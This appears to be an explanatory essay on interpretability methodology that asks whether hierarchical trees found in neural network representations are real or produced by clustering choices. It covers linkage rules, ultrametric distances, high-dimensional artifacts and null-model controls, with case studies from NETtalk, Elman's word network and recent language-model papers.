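# Do trained neural networks have hierarchical structure, or do analysts impose it?

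## What it means to say that a network has a hierarchy

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output using long lists of numbers. Researchers who examine those numbers often report a hierarchy in which the numbers for owls lie close to those for other birds, the birds lie together within a wider region of animals, and the animals lie within a still wider region of living things. Such a tree would briefly summarize what the network has learned. But reports of one are hard to judge, because some standard methods produce a tree from any data, even random numbers, and others break up a hierarchy that is really there.

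### Representations, units, features and concept vectors

A network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using stored values called weights, and passes on a new list. The list a layer computes for an input, a word or a concept is a representation. It is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A unit is a single component of the layer, such as one neuron. A layer with 2,048 units gives each photograph a position in a 2,048-dimensional space, and the distance between two positions roughly indicates how similarly that layer encodes the two photographs.

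Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples, so that the outputs come closer to the right ones, such as the correct label for a picture or the actual next word of a text. Nobody writes "an owl is a bird" into the program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that people design how a model learns, not what it learns. Finding out whether a trained network contains anything like a tree therefore requires measurement. The same measurements work on an untrained network, because it also computes a vector for every photograph.

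A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network encodes, such as "shows feathers". Early work looked for features in single units, but this often fails because many units take high values for several unrelated things. Current work more often looks for a direction in the space, which is a fixed combination of units. The further a representation lies along that direction, the more of the property it has. Authors define "feature" differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among its meanings. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if it is causally relevant to how the model expresses the concept. Under their definition, saying that "the features form a tree" also makes a causal claim, which would need separate evidence under the looser definitions.

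An analyst estimates a concept vector from examples. The simplest method is to average the representations of many birds and use the result, which has a length as well as a direction, to represent "bird". Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, describe a more demanding version, due to Kiho Park and colleagues, in which the vector has to support certain operations. For example, shifting a representation from "bird" towards "fish" should change which kind of animal the model expresses without changing the probability that it is an animal.

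### Trees, and the usual reference tree

Every owl is a bird, every bird is an animal, and every animal is an organism. Groups like these form a tree, or nested hierarchy, when any two of them either share no members or one contains the other. All birds are animals and no flowers are, so birds, animals and flowers fit into one tree. "Mammals" and "things that fly" can't both be in the same tree, because they overlap without either containing the other. Bats belong to both groups, dogs only to the first, and owls only to the second.

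A concept often falls under several broader ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) defines one concept as the parent of another if it is more general and the child's presence typically implies the parent's. A child can have several parents, so the hierarchy is a graph whose links run from general to specific and never loop back. A strict tree is the special case in which no concept has more than one parent.

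Researchers who want a tree to compare a network with mostly use WordNet, a database of English that a group at Princeton University began to build by hand in the 1980s. It groups synonyms together and connects the groups by "is a kind of" links. The chain from "dog" to "animal", for example, passes through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate. Some entries have more than one parent, so WordNet is not itself a tree. Nava and Wyart, who use it as their working definition of the hierarchy, turn it into one by choosing parents so that entries sit as deep below the root as possible, dropping words that are ambiguous within their vocabulary, and closing up the gaps. These steps are reasonable, but they make the reference tree partly the analysts' own construction.

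In a WordNet tree, the broad categories are themselves words, and "animal" has its own vector just as "owl" does. A dendrogram, the tree diagram that clustering algorithms produce, has items only at the tips of its branches. The point where "owl" and "robin" join has a number for how far apart they were, and the person reading the diagram adds the label "bird".

### Two other hierarchies with the same name

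"Hierarchical" can also refer to the stacking of layers. In the image networks that *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes, the first layer operates on the image and each later layer operates on the output of the previous one. This order is part of the network's architecture and exists before training.

"Hierarchy" can also refer to the progression from simple to complex visual features. Barez and colleagues and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) both trace this idea to Zeiler and Fergus (2014), who visualised what the layers of a trained image network detect and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. This is a real finding about what networks learn, but the relation between simple and complex features is closer to that of part and whole than to that of a category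 and its members. For example, an edge is part of a picture of an owl, not a category that includes owls.

Neither of these bears on whether "owl" sits inside "bird" inside "animal". Nested categories can appear even without a deep stack of layers. Word2vec is a simple method that gives each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. Nava and Wyart found a broad split between plants and animals in such vectors, followed by narrower splits, such as between birds and fish.

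### Where the analyst's choices enter

Analysts obtain trees in three ways. The first is clustering, which needs no labels. An algorithm repeatedly merges the closest items or groups, and the analyst chooses the items, the measure of distance between two vectors and the rule for the distance between two groups. The second is to start with a tree such as WordNet and fit a transformation of the representations that reproduces the tree. The analyst chooses the tree, the words to keep and how flexible the transformation can be. The third is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rebuilds each representation from a few features in a large learned dictionary, and then link broad features to narrow ones. The analyst chooses the size of the dictionary, how many features can be active at once and what counts as a link.

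Each of these choices can change the answer. On the last one, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that a common linking rule, under which a child feature should be active only when its parent is, often pairs features with unrelated meanings. Grandien and colleagues observe that the field has no agreed requirements for a meaningful hierarchy of features.

The general worry is older than the current methods. In *Structural Inference of Hierarchies in Networks*, Clauset, Moore and Newman (2006) studied networks such as friendships in a karate club, not neural networks, but they extended the point to the clustering algorithms of machine learning. They wrote that it is unclear how far the resulting trees reflect true structure and how far "they are artifacts of the algorithm itself". They added that the usual algorithms return a single tree and don't show how many others would have done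 about as well.

For *n* items, the number of possible trees with two-way branching is 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2*n* − 3), or 15 for four items and more than 34 million for ten. When Clauset and colleagues sampled trees according to how well each explained the data, they found many that did about equally well. They concluded that any single best tree was likely to be overfit, meaning that it follows accidents of the data.

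### Five claims

A statement that a network "has a hierarchy" can mean any of the following, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. An analyst can draw a tree from the network's representations.
2. The tree fits them better than such trees fit unstructured data.
3. A tree fits them better than a different shape does.
4. The tree matches a taxonomy known in advance.
5. The model's outputs depend on the tree.

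These claims are ordered by ambition, not by strict logic. A set of vectors can contain enough information to recover part of WordNet and still look, as a whole, more like a map than a tree. Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the claims below it, and establishing a claim does not automatically settle those above it.

Drawing a tree of a network's representations shows almost nothing about the network itself. Suppose a network places the words "freezing", "cold", "warm" and "hot" at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.1 along a line. Hierarchical clustering joins the first two words, then the last two, then the two pairs. The resulting tree shows two distinct groups, although the words are almost evenly spaced along a single scale. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, clustered the hidden units of a trained network by how each correlated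 with the network's inputs and outputs, and reported that this reveals a tree-structured relationship among them. That tree may well be a useful summary, but hierarchical clustering would have produced a tree for any set of units.

Comparing two diagrams by eye is somewhat better than judging one alone, because it at least shows a difference between two models under the same procedure. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (2018) reports a clearly defined hierarchy in the dendrogram of an image network trained on broader labels, but not in that of a network trained on narrower ones. The reader still has to decide how clear a hierarchy must look.

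*What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) distinguishes "constructive" aims, where people group data for convenience, from "realist" aims, where they want to discover structure that exists regardless of how they group the data. Someone who needs an index to thousands of features has a constructive aim, and a dendrogram may serve it well even if the network itself has no hierarchy. Hennig argues that even for realist aims, the data alone cannot reveal the real structure, because the researcher has to decide what would count as real. For instance, men and women are real categories, but the answers to an attitude survey may not reflect them.

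If a tree fits a network's representations better than it would fit unstructured data, the distances between those representations are not just noise. The structure may still not be a tree. The four temperature words would probably pass this test even though they lie on a line, because points on a line are far more orderly than random points in a large space. The structure also may not come from training. Photographs of owls resemble each other before any network processes them, and an untrained network is likely to preserve some of that resemblance.

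Representations can also form shapes other than a tree. Nava and Wyart cite earlier results in which the months fall on a circle and cities are laid out as on a map. A clustering algorithm will still sort the twelve months into branches, but to do so it has to cut the circle somewhere, perhaps between two neighbouring months. If a tree describes the representations better than a circle, a line or a flat set of groups, then nesting is a good description of them, but only relative to the shapes someone tried. Even then, the branches may not be ones that people have names for, and the model may not use them.

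If a network's representations match WordNet, and the match disappears when the analyst shuffles which vector belongs to which word, the representations contain information about the taxonomy. The match does not explain how that information got there. Nava and Wyart derive much the same geometry solely from how often words occur near one another in text, so the match may not come from special machinery for handling categories. A failed match does not rule out a hierarchy either. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses but people have no words for, and these could be neatly nested while agreeing poorly with WordNet.

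Only the last claim concerns what the model does with the tree. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that an analyst can decode from a representation and information that later stages of the computation use. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) trained linear maps to read a concept's parent from the internal states of four language models, then edited those states to see whether the predicted parent would change. For plants, animals and other organisms in Qwen3 14B, the maps identified the right parent in 80% of cases, but the edits worked in 12%. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%.

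Successful edits would show that the outputs depend on the edited directions. They would not show what role those directions play in the computation, which Hu and colleagues distinguish from dependence. They might also test only a single link in the hierarchy. If an edit changes the model's answer about what kind of thing an owl is, a claim about the whole tree would still require its answers about animals and organisms to change or stay the same as the tree implies.

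### Missing a hierarchy that exists

The opposite error, missing a tree that is present in the representations, gets less attention. An analyst can easily make it by looking at the wrong objects. Hu and colleagues cite brain recordings in which researchers could still read information about a task from a population of cells after excluding every cell that was individually selective for it. If a network spreads "bird" and "animal" over many units in the same way, a dendrogram of single units could show no clear tree.

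Sparse autoencoders carry a version of this risk. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every sparse autoencoder design assumes that features are arranged in a particular way and can miss features arranged differently. Grandien and colleagues found that one known fault, feature absorption, systematically damages the hierarchies these models yield. In absorption, a broad feature stays inactive on cases that a narrower one already covers. An "animal" feature that is inactive whenever the "owl" feature is active will look unrelated to it, although every owl is an animal.

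One can test for this error by building a known tree into artificial data and checking whether the method recovers it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al., 2025) did this with a small tree in which features on different levels were perpendicular and features on the same level could overlap. None of the existing sparse autoencoders it tested reproduced this arrangement faithfully, including one trained with a hierarchical objective.

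## Building a dendrogram of units or concepts

Many of the trees that researchers draw of units or concepts come from agglomerative clustering, which builds a tree by repeatedly merging the most similar items. Murtagh and Contreras (2011), in *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering*, call it the dominant approach to constructing nested classifications. *ELKI* (2019), the documentation of a data-analysis library, traces the method to a paper by P. H. Sneath on using computers in taxonomy. Biologists who cluster organisms have good reason to expect a tree, because organisms descend from common ancestors, but nothing guarantees that the units of a neural network form one.

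### The algorithm

The analyst first chooses what to cluster. A network's activity on a set of words forms a table with one row for each word and one column for each unit. Clustering the rows gives a tree of words, and clustering the columns gives a tree of units.

The analyst then represents each item as a vector. For a word, this is usually its representation at some layer, often averaged over many contexts. For a unit, it can be the unit's activity on each input, its weights, or its correlations with the network's inputs and outputs.

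The analyst also has to choose a distance between vectors. Suppose the vectors are (1, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 0). By straight-line (Euclidean) distance, (1, 1) is 1.0 away from (1, 0) and about 5.7 away from (5, 5). Cosine distance compares only directions, so the distance between (1, 1) and (5, 5) is zero. Clustering therefore merges (1, 1) with (1, 0) first under Euclidean distance, but with (5, 5) first under cosine distance.

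After that the algorithm runs by itself. It starts with every item in its own group, merges the two closest groups, and records the distance between them as the height of the join. It then computes the distance from the new group to each of the others and repeats until a single group remains. For *n* items this always takes *n* − 1 merges.

Agglomerative clustering produces a tree even from random vectors, because it repeatedly merges the two closest groups, however far apart they are, and never splits a group once it has formed.

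### Linkage rules

Once a group has several members, the analyst needs a linkage rule to define its distance from other groups. In the table below, group A has *p* members, group B has *q* members, and *d*(*a*, *b*) is the distance between a member of A and a member of B. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to six points on a line, at 0, 1.0, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and 6.0.

| Linkage rule | Distance between groups A and B | Heights of the five joins |
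|---|---|---|
| Single | the smallest *d*(*a*, *b*) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 |
| Complete | the largest *d*(*a*, *b*) | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 3.3, 6.0 |
| Average | the sum of all *d*(*a*, *b*), divided by *pq* | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 2.2, 3.7 |
| Ward | *pq*/(*p* + *q*) × (distance between the means of A and B)² | 0.50, 0.72, 0.98, 4.84, 18.25 |

Ward's rule measures how much a merge would increase the sum of squared distances from each item to the mean of its group. The points at 0 and 1.0 have a mean of 0.5, and each lies 0.5 away from it, so merging them adds 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

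Lance and Williams brought rules like these under one formula in the 1960s. When groups *i* and *j* merge, the distance from the new group to any other group *k* is

*a*₁*d*(*k*, *i*) + *a*₂*d*(*k*, *j*) + *b* *d*(*i*, *j*) + *c* |*d*(*k*, *i*) − *d*(*k*, *j*)|.

Setting *a*₁ = *a*₂ = ½, *b* = 0 and *c* = −½ gives the smaller of the two old distances, which is single linkage. Changing *c* to +½ gives the larger one, which is complete linkage. According to *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026), about 20 algorithms now fit the formula or its extensions.

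### Six points with no hierarchy

Like the four temperature words, the six points lie along a single scale and form no separate groups. The gaps between them grow slowly from 1.0 to 1.4.

Single linkage joins 0 and 1.0, then adds 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and 6.0 one at a time, so the dendrogram looks like a staircase. A textbook chapter from Stanford NLP calls this chaining and explains that single linkage considers only the closest pair of items, so a chain can grow long whatever the group's overall shape. The staircase is fairly accurate here because it doesn't suggest separate categories.

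Complete linkage pairs 0 with 1.0, 2.1 with 3.3, and 4.6 with 6.0. It then joins the two lower pairs at a height of 3.3 and everything at 6.0. The result looks like a small taxonomy, with three tight pairs, two of which belong to a broader category. Here the linkage rule creates the long vertical stretches without a join, such as the one between 1.4 and 3.3, that readers often take as a sign of real clusters. For points on a line, complete linkage sets a group's height to its full width, and a group of four evenly spaced points is about three times as wide as a pair. The tree also puts the points at 3.3 and 4.6 on opposite sides of its deepest division, although they are only 1.3 apart.

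Average linkage and Ward's rule produce the same branches as complete linkage. Ward's heights make the division look much deeper, since the last join is about 37 times as high as the first. Some of that difference depends on the plotted scale, since a program that shows the square root of twice the added spread would put the first join at 1.0 and the last at about 6.0. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, found that common software packages implement Ward's method differently, including how they express the merging criterion. Heights from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same version of the method.

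The apparent taxonomy is also fragile. Moving the first point from 0 to −0.2 makes 1.0 and 2.1 the closest pair, and complete linkage then returns two groups of three instead of three pairs. Researchers sometimes check for such instability by rebuilding the tree under other conditions. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) does this for a dendrogram of methods that trace a model's outputs to its training data. It uses average linkage and compares the heights at which each pair of items first joins across several models and datasets. This check can expose a tree that depends on chance, but a stable tree can still be misleading, because accurate measurements of the original six points will produce the same three pairs every time.

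The analyst also has to cut a dendrogram to turn it into a list of groups. Cutting the complete-linkage tree at a height of 2 gives three groups, and cutting it at 4 gives two. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) reports that it clustered concepts in the language model Gemma-2-2B using average linkage and an automatic cutting method, with settings that favour many small clusters, and that it left some concepts unassigned.

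### NETtalk and Elman's word tree

Researchers were clustering hidden-unit activity in neural networks by the late 1980s. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained NETtalk, a network that turned English spelling into speech sounds. It received seven letters at a time and output the sound of the middle one. For each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, they averaged each hidden unit's activity, producing a vector of 80 numbers, one per unit. They then clustered the 79 vectors using Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

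The tree separated vowels completely from consonants. It then divided the vowels by letter, but grouped the consonants more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from some details, so the structure wasn't an accident of one training run. It could still reflect the experimenters' choices, because they had trained the network to output 21 articulatory features, such as voicing and vowel height. These training targets already carried much of the information that separates vowels from consonants.

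Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, removed that kind of help from the inputs. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from simple templates, such as a noun for a person, a verb of eating and a noun for a food. Each of the 29 words had an arbitrary code perpendicular to all the others, so the codes contained no information about meaning or grammar. He trained a network to predict the next word, then averaged the activity of its 150 hidden units over every occurrence of each word and clustered the averages.

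The resulting tree divided verbs from nouns, nouns into animate and inanimate, and animate nouns into humans and animals. Elman noted that the averages for words of one category could look alike even without learning, because hidden activity depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one category follow similar words. He therefore also clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual occurrences and reported that none landed in the branch of a different word, which supports the groups at the bottom of the tree. The categories at the top match the templates he used to write the sentences, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of the clustering algorithm.

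A follow-up paper, *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, clustered the hidden units of such networks in various ways. Many different measures gave similar results, which makes it less likely that one particular distance or linkage rule created the groups. The clusters also appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences, so the network may have been reproducing structure that an analyst could have found directly in the text.

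### Watanabe's tree of hidden units

The trees from NETtalk and Elman's network have sounds and words at their tips, while Watanabe's has hidden units. In an earlier paper, *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017), Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino had grouped the units of each layer by their patterns of connections. Such methods divide the units into a fixed number of groups, and the result can change greatly with the number chosen. A dendrogram avoids this choice by including a division for every possible number.

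Watanabe keeps the signs of each unit's correlations with the network's inputs and outputs. The signs show whether the unit's activity tends to rise or fall with each pixel's brightness and each output's value. One of the two test networks recognised handwritten MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, so each of its units has a vector of 196 input correlations and 10 output correlations.

Watanabe treats two units as having the same role if their vectors are identical or exactly opposite, so the next step aligns the signs. The procedure picks a unit at random, gives its vector whichever sign makes it more similar overall to the other vectors, and repeats this 5,000 times. Units then merge at lower heights in the dendrogram because their vectors are more alike. Ignoring sign is sensible if the question is which information a unit carries, since later weights can reverse the sign. But it can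 group a unit that responds to a 6 with one that responds to everything except a 6.

Watanabe then applied Ward's rule and examined the digit network at 4, 8 and 16 clusters. At the coarsest level, one cluster correlated with dark pixels in the shape of a 6 and light pixels in the shape of a 7, and with a higher output for "6" and a lower one for "7". Another cluster responded to the region that a 0 covers and correlated most strongly with the output for "0". These descriptions are plausible and easy to understand. The splits further down are less informative. For example, one cluster divides into a part with almost the same role as the whole and a part whose correlations with the outputs are all below 0.2 in absolute value. The algorithm will produce splits like this because the tree has to continue down to single units.

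The other network predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months of prices. Its three main clusters had similar correlations with the three outputs but used different inputs. One relied on prices from one month earlier and from one, two and three years earlier, a seasonal pattern. Another correlated with prices from 8, 20 and 32 months earlier, and the third used most months about equally. Watanabe finds the similar output correlations interesting, but they may partly result from how the units were described. Each unit's vector has 108 input correlations (three prices over 36 months) and only 3 output correlations, so differences in inputs largely determine which units merge.

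Watanabe writes that there is no way to determine which clustering criterion best represents a trained network, because nobody can state mathematically what makes a result interpretable. He leaves a statistical evaluation to future work. The paper also has no dendrogram from an untrained network or from random vectors, so readers can't tell how much of the branching is specific to trained networks. The descriptions of individual clusters can be right even if the tree connecting them is not meaningful.

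### Python constructs in CSP-Atlas

Recent studies use the same algorithms on language models, and often draw larger conclusions from the results. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) examined an eight-layer language model trained on Python code. The study covers 106 concepts: 43 syntactic constructs, such as loops and import statements, and 63 built-in objects, such as lists. For each concept, Wilam found the units that were active across many different programs containing it. To separate a construct from its keyword, he ran programs in which a word such as "break" appeared only in a comment or a piece of text, and removed the units that responded there.

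This leaves a set of units for each concept. Wilam measured the distance between two sets as 1 minus their Jaccard index (the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either), then clustered the sets with Ward's method. Two forms of import were grouped with "break", "continue", "pass" and "assert". These six constructs have little in common in meaning, but Wilam observes that each is a single statement with no nested block of code, and concludes that the model organises constructs by computational structure instead of meaning.

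The six concepts form one cluster at layer 3 when the analyst cuts the tree into four groups. At later layers, including layer 5, where the signal specific to constructs is strongest on average, they remain closer to one another than to other concepts but fall into at least two of the four branches. Their similarity is therefore better supported than their place in a tree. The explanation for their similarity is also open to question, because Wilam places Python's "return" statement among constructs that need bodies, targets or other structure, even though it too is a single statement with no nested block. A smaller complication is that Ward's rule relies on the means of vectors, which sets of units don't directly have, so the heights in the tree may no longer measure added spread.

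Wilam also describes a "four-tier hierarchy", which ranks concepts by how far the units respond to them and not just to their keywords. Constructs with no keyword of their own come first, then the six single statements, then the other constructs with keywords, and finally the built-in objects. No tier contains another, so this isn't a nested hierarchy, and the dendrogram gives no evidence for it. Wilam says that the study is observational and that he has not tested whether disabling the units impairs the model's handling of the constructs.

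### Comparing ten modules with twenty

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, infer a hierarchy without building a dendrogram. They studied three Qwen2.5 language models using 8,400 text samples from seven categories, including coding, mathematics and writing. Their algorithm jointly divides the units and samples into *K* modules, with each unit and sample in exactly one module. It starts from a rough division and moves units and samples between modules one at a time to increase a score. The score is the average activity of units on the samples in their own module, multiplied by a term that is larger when the modules are similar in size.

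Yu and colleagues ran this separately for several values of *K*, then compared the results for 10 and 20 modules in the 3-billion-parameter model. The 10-module result had a "Writing" module, while the 20-module result had modules for creative, formal and professional writing. Narrower modules, such as one for code analysis and debugging, similarly replaced "Algorithmic Programming". Yu and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy of functions within the model.

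This design is better than a dendrogram in one respect. The runs are separate, so nothing forces the 20 modules to fit inside the 10, and nesting would be a real finding. But the comparison Yu and colleagues describe is between the modules' names, which another language model produced by summarising the samples that activated each module most. A module called "Creative Writing" may contain few of the units that made up "Writing". A direct check would measure what share of each of the 20 modules' units comes from a single one of the 10, and compare that with the share expected by chance. The hierarchy would be convincing if 95% of the units in "Creative Writing" came from "Writing", but if only 20% did, the two modules would have few units in common despite their similar names.

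In other results from the paper, a simple classifier given only each module's activity identified a sample's category with 74% accuracy for 10 modules, compared with 73% for modules from agglomerative clustering. Accuracy was 82% with 15 modules and 81% with 20. These figures support using the modules to summarize what the units do, but a set of unrelated modules could score just as well.

### Why an outlier joins last

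Fu (2026), in *Neural Expectation-Maximization and Meta-Models*, reads more into a dendrogram than any of these papers. He proposes that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses the words of a text to infer a hidden hierarchy of causes, with a single root cause at the top. To look for this hierarchy, he collected the last-layer vector of each token (a word or piece of a word) in movie reviews and posts from the social network X, then clustered the vectors by cosine similarity with single linkage.

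Compound words and phrases such as "cleaned up" merged early, and some pronouns joined next to the things they referred to. The last item to join was the class token, a marker that some models add to every text and whose vector they use for classification. Fu takes this as a sign that the models recognise the class token as the root cause.

A simpler explanation is that single linkage merges isolated items last. An item can't join any group at a height lower than the distance to its nearest neighbour, so if that distance is greater than every step needed to link the other items, it joins last. Suppose we add a seventh point at 9.0 to the six points on the line. The largest gap among the original points is 1.4, and the new point is 3.0 from its nearest neighbour, so it joins last whether it represents a root cause, a measurement error or a word in another language. Under complete linkage,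 the same point joins the pair at 4.6 and 6.0 before the final merge, so its position at the top depends on the linkage rule. A point at 20 would join last under either rule.

There are good reasons to expect a class token to be an outlier, since it isn't a word and models use its vector for a different purpose. Before clustering, Fu removed the other markers that don't stand for words, such as those for padding and the end of a text. Those are also the items most likely to lie far from the words, so leaving them in would have shown whether the class token is special. One of the four models, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, has no class token, so it can't support the claim about root causes.

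The diagram doesn't match the theory very well either. In Fu's account the root cause sits above the words and generates them, but in the dendrogram the class token is at a tip like every word, and the top of the tree is only the final merge. An easy control would be to cluster a random vector along with each text's words. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost everything. If the words are more similar to one another than to the random vector, it will join after all of them, and by Fu's reading it would be a root cause too.

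## Testing a dendrogram against data with no hierarchy

Fu's study lacked a control in which a random vector is clustered together with a text's words. That control would be a simple use of a null model, which is artificial or altered data that lack the structure in question but keep other properties of the real data. If the same procedure produces an equally convincing tree from the null data, the original tree is not evidence of a hierarchy. The comparison requires a measure of how convincing a tree is, and analysts usually start with how well the distances between items fit a dendrogram.

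### Distances that fit a dendrogram exactly

In a dendrogram, the distance between two items is the height at which they first join. Suppose "owl" and "robin" join at a height of 1, and "trout" joins them at 3. The two birds are then 1 apart, and each is 3 from the trout. The same pattern holds for any three items, because the last one to join is equally far from the other two. The two largest distances are equal, and the third is no larger. Distances with this property for every triple form an ultrametric. The usual way to write the condition is the ultrametric inequality, which must hold for all items *x*, *y* and *z*:

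*d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ max{*d*(*x*, *y*), *d*(*y*, *z*)}.

Points on a line violate it badly. For example, 0, 1.0 and 2.1 have distances of 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1.

The cophenetic correlation measures how closely a dendrogram matches the distances used to build it. It is the Pearson correlation, over all pairs of items, between the original distance and the height at which the pair joins. For the six points at 0, 1.0, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and 6.0, average linkage gives a correlation of 0.68. Average linkage sets each height to the mean of the distances it replaces, so the correlation can never be negative, and its square is the share of the variation in distances that the tree reproduces, here 46%. Because the algorithm builds the tree from these same distances, the tree will reproduce some of their variation even if they are pure noise.

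A high cophenetic correlation can come from a single division. Average linkage on points at 0, 1.0, 2.1, 20, 21.0 and 22.1 gives a correlation of 0.99. The points form two groups of three, with almost even spacing within each group. Nearly all the variation in distance comes from the large gap between the groups, so the smaller branches hardly affect the score. A hierarchy in which owls belong to birds and birds to animals has at least two levels, and a correlation of 0.99 doesn't show that the second level exists.

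### Why random vectors look hierarchical

Representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and in such spaces even random points nearly satisfy the ultrametric inequality. For example, if vectors of length 1 point in random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two of them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√2,048, or about 0.022. The distance between them is √(2 − 2 × cosine), or about 1.414 ± 0.016. Any three of these vectors form a nearly equilateral triangle, whose two longest sides differ on average by less than 1%. A dendrogram can therefore reproduce the distances to within about 1%, even though the data have no hierarchy.

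Murtagh measured this effect in *The Remarkable Simplicity of Very High Dimensional Data* (2008). He sampled 300 triangles from each of several artificial data sets and counted a triangle as ultrametric if the angles opposite its two longest sides differed by no more than 2 degrees. In a nearly equilateral triangle, this tolerance lets those two sides differ in length by about 2%. The table shows his results for a single Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of 100 points and for two well-separated Gaussian groups of 100 points each.

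| Dimensions | One cloud: ultrametric | One cloud: equilateral | Two groups: ultrametric | Two groups: equilateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13% | 1% | 8% | 0% |
| 200 | 36% | 14% | 23% | 4% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 77% | 62% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 98% | 98% | 96% | 22% |

At 2,000 dimensions, the cloud with no structure scores higher than the data with two real groups because of its equilateral triangles. These satisfy the inequality, but they give no reason to prefer one tree over another, because every item is equally far from every other item. In the two-group data at 20,000 dimensions, 74% of the triangles are isosceles with a short base. This is about the expected share, since roughly three-quarters of all triples take two points from one group and one from the other. The isosceles share is therefore the more informative number, but here it comes from two groups with no nesting inside them.

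Murtagh argues that very high-dimensional data have a simple, hierarchical structure, which makes clusters easier to find and speeds up searches for similar items. That may be right for building an index, but the same results mean that, without a baseline, a high share of ultrametric triples is almost no evidence that a network has learned a hierarchy. The cophenetic correlation is less affected by this problem because it depends only on how distances vary around their average.

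Distances become nearly equal only when the variation is spread over many directions, so the number of units in a layer doesn't determine the baseline either. For Gaussian data, Murtagh gives the condition that ∑*λ*² / (∑*λ*)² approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, where each *λ* is the variance along one principal direction. With 2,048 equal variances, the ratio is 1/2,048, but if a single direction holds half of the total variance, the ratio is at least 1/4 however many dimensions there are. A null model with the wrong spread of variances can therefore make real representations look more or less tree-like than they are.

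### Choosing a null model

Null models differ in which properties of the real data they keep. A difference between the real data and a null model gives information only about the properties that the model removes. The table describes four null models for a dendrogram of words or other items.

| Null model | Keeps | Removes | A difference supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among the vectors | All vectors and distances, and the dendrogram's shape | The link between vectors and names | The tree matches known categories |
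| Each coordinate permuted separately across items | The values of each coordinate | Relationships between coordinates | Coordinates vary together |
| Gaussian with the same covariance | The mean and the spread in every direction | Clusters, curves and other non-Gaussian shapes | The items are not one Gaussian cloud |
| Same architecture, untrained | The inputs and the network's design | The effects of training | Training changed the structure |

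Shuffling labels can't show that the data have a hierarchy, because it only moves the names at the tips of the dendrogram and leaves the branches unchanged. It is the right control for a claim that the dendrogram matches a set of categories, and studies that compare word vectors with WordNet use it this way.

Permuting coordinates is easy but often too weak a test. It destroys every correlation between units, so the null data vary in more independent directions than the real data, and the distances between items are more nearly equal. Almost any real representation will differ from such null data, including one with no hierarchy, in which all the items lie along a line.

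A Gaussian null with the same covariance as the data avoids this problem because it keeps the long and short directions of the cloud. But the covariance is hard to estimate from too few items. Elman's dendrogram has 29 words in a space of 150 units, and 29 points can vary in at most 28 directions, so the data contain no information about the other 122. This null also fails when the tree groups units by their correlations, because the covariance between units is then the structure being tested, and null data with the same covariance would produce the same tree. In that case, it is better to permute each unit's activity separately across inputs.

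Of the four comparisons, only the untrained network isolates the effect of learning. Elman's word averages might look alike even without learning. To check, an analyst could run the same sentences through copies of the network with random weights and measure how much of the tree remains. It is better to use several copies, since random networks also differ from one another. A difference between the trained and untrained networks would still not show that the learned structure is a tree.

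For any of these null models, the analyst computes the same score on the real data and on many null data sets. The p-value is the share of null scores at least as high as the real score. Analysts usually count the real score as one of the null scores so that the p-value is never zero. With 10,000 null data sets, the smallest possible p-value is then about 0.0001.

In *Hierarchical clustering of bipartite data sets based on the statistical significance of coincidences*, Tamarit, Pereda and Cuesta (2020) generated 100 items and 400 features, and gave each item each feature with a probability of one half. Clustering these random data still produced a dendrogram with many branches. When they built the data from two unconnected halves, the tree recovered both groups exactly, but it also had weak branches inside each group, which they attribute to random fluctuations. A correct top split is therefore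 not enough to show that the branches below it reflect real structure.

Their remedy is to build the null model into the distance by calculating the probability that two items would share at least as many features as observed if features were assigned at random. This matters for trees of concepts based on sets of units, such as Wilam's, if the sets differ in size. Two random sets of 100 units out of 1,000 share about 10, which gives a Jaccard index of 5%. Two random sets of 500 share about 250, which gives 33%. Clustering by the Jaccard index could therefore group concepts just because many units respond to each of them.

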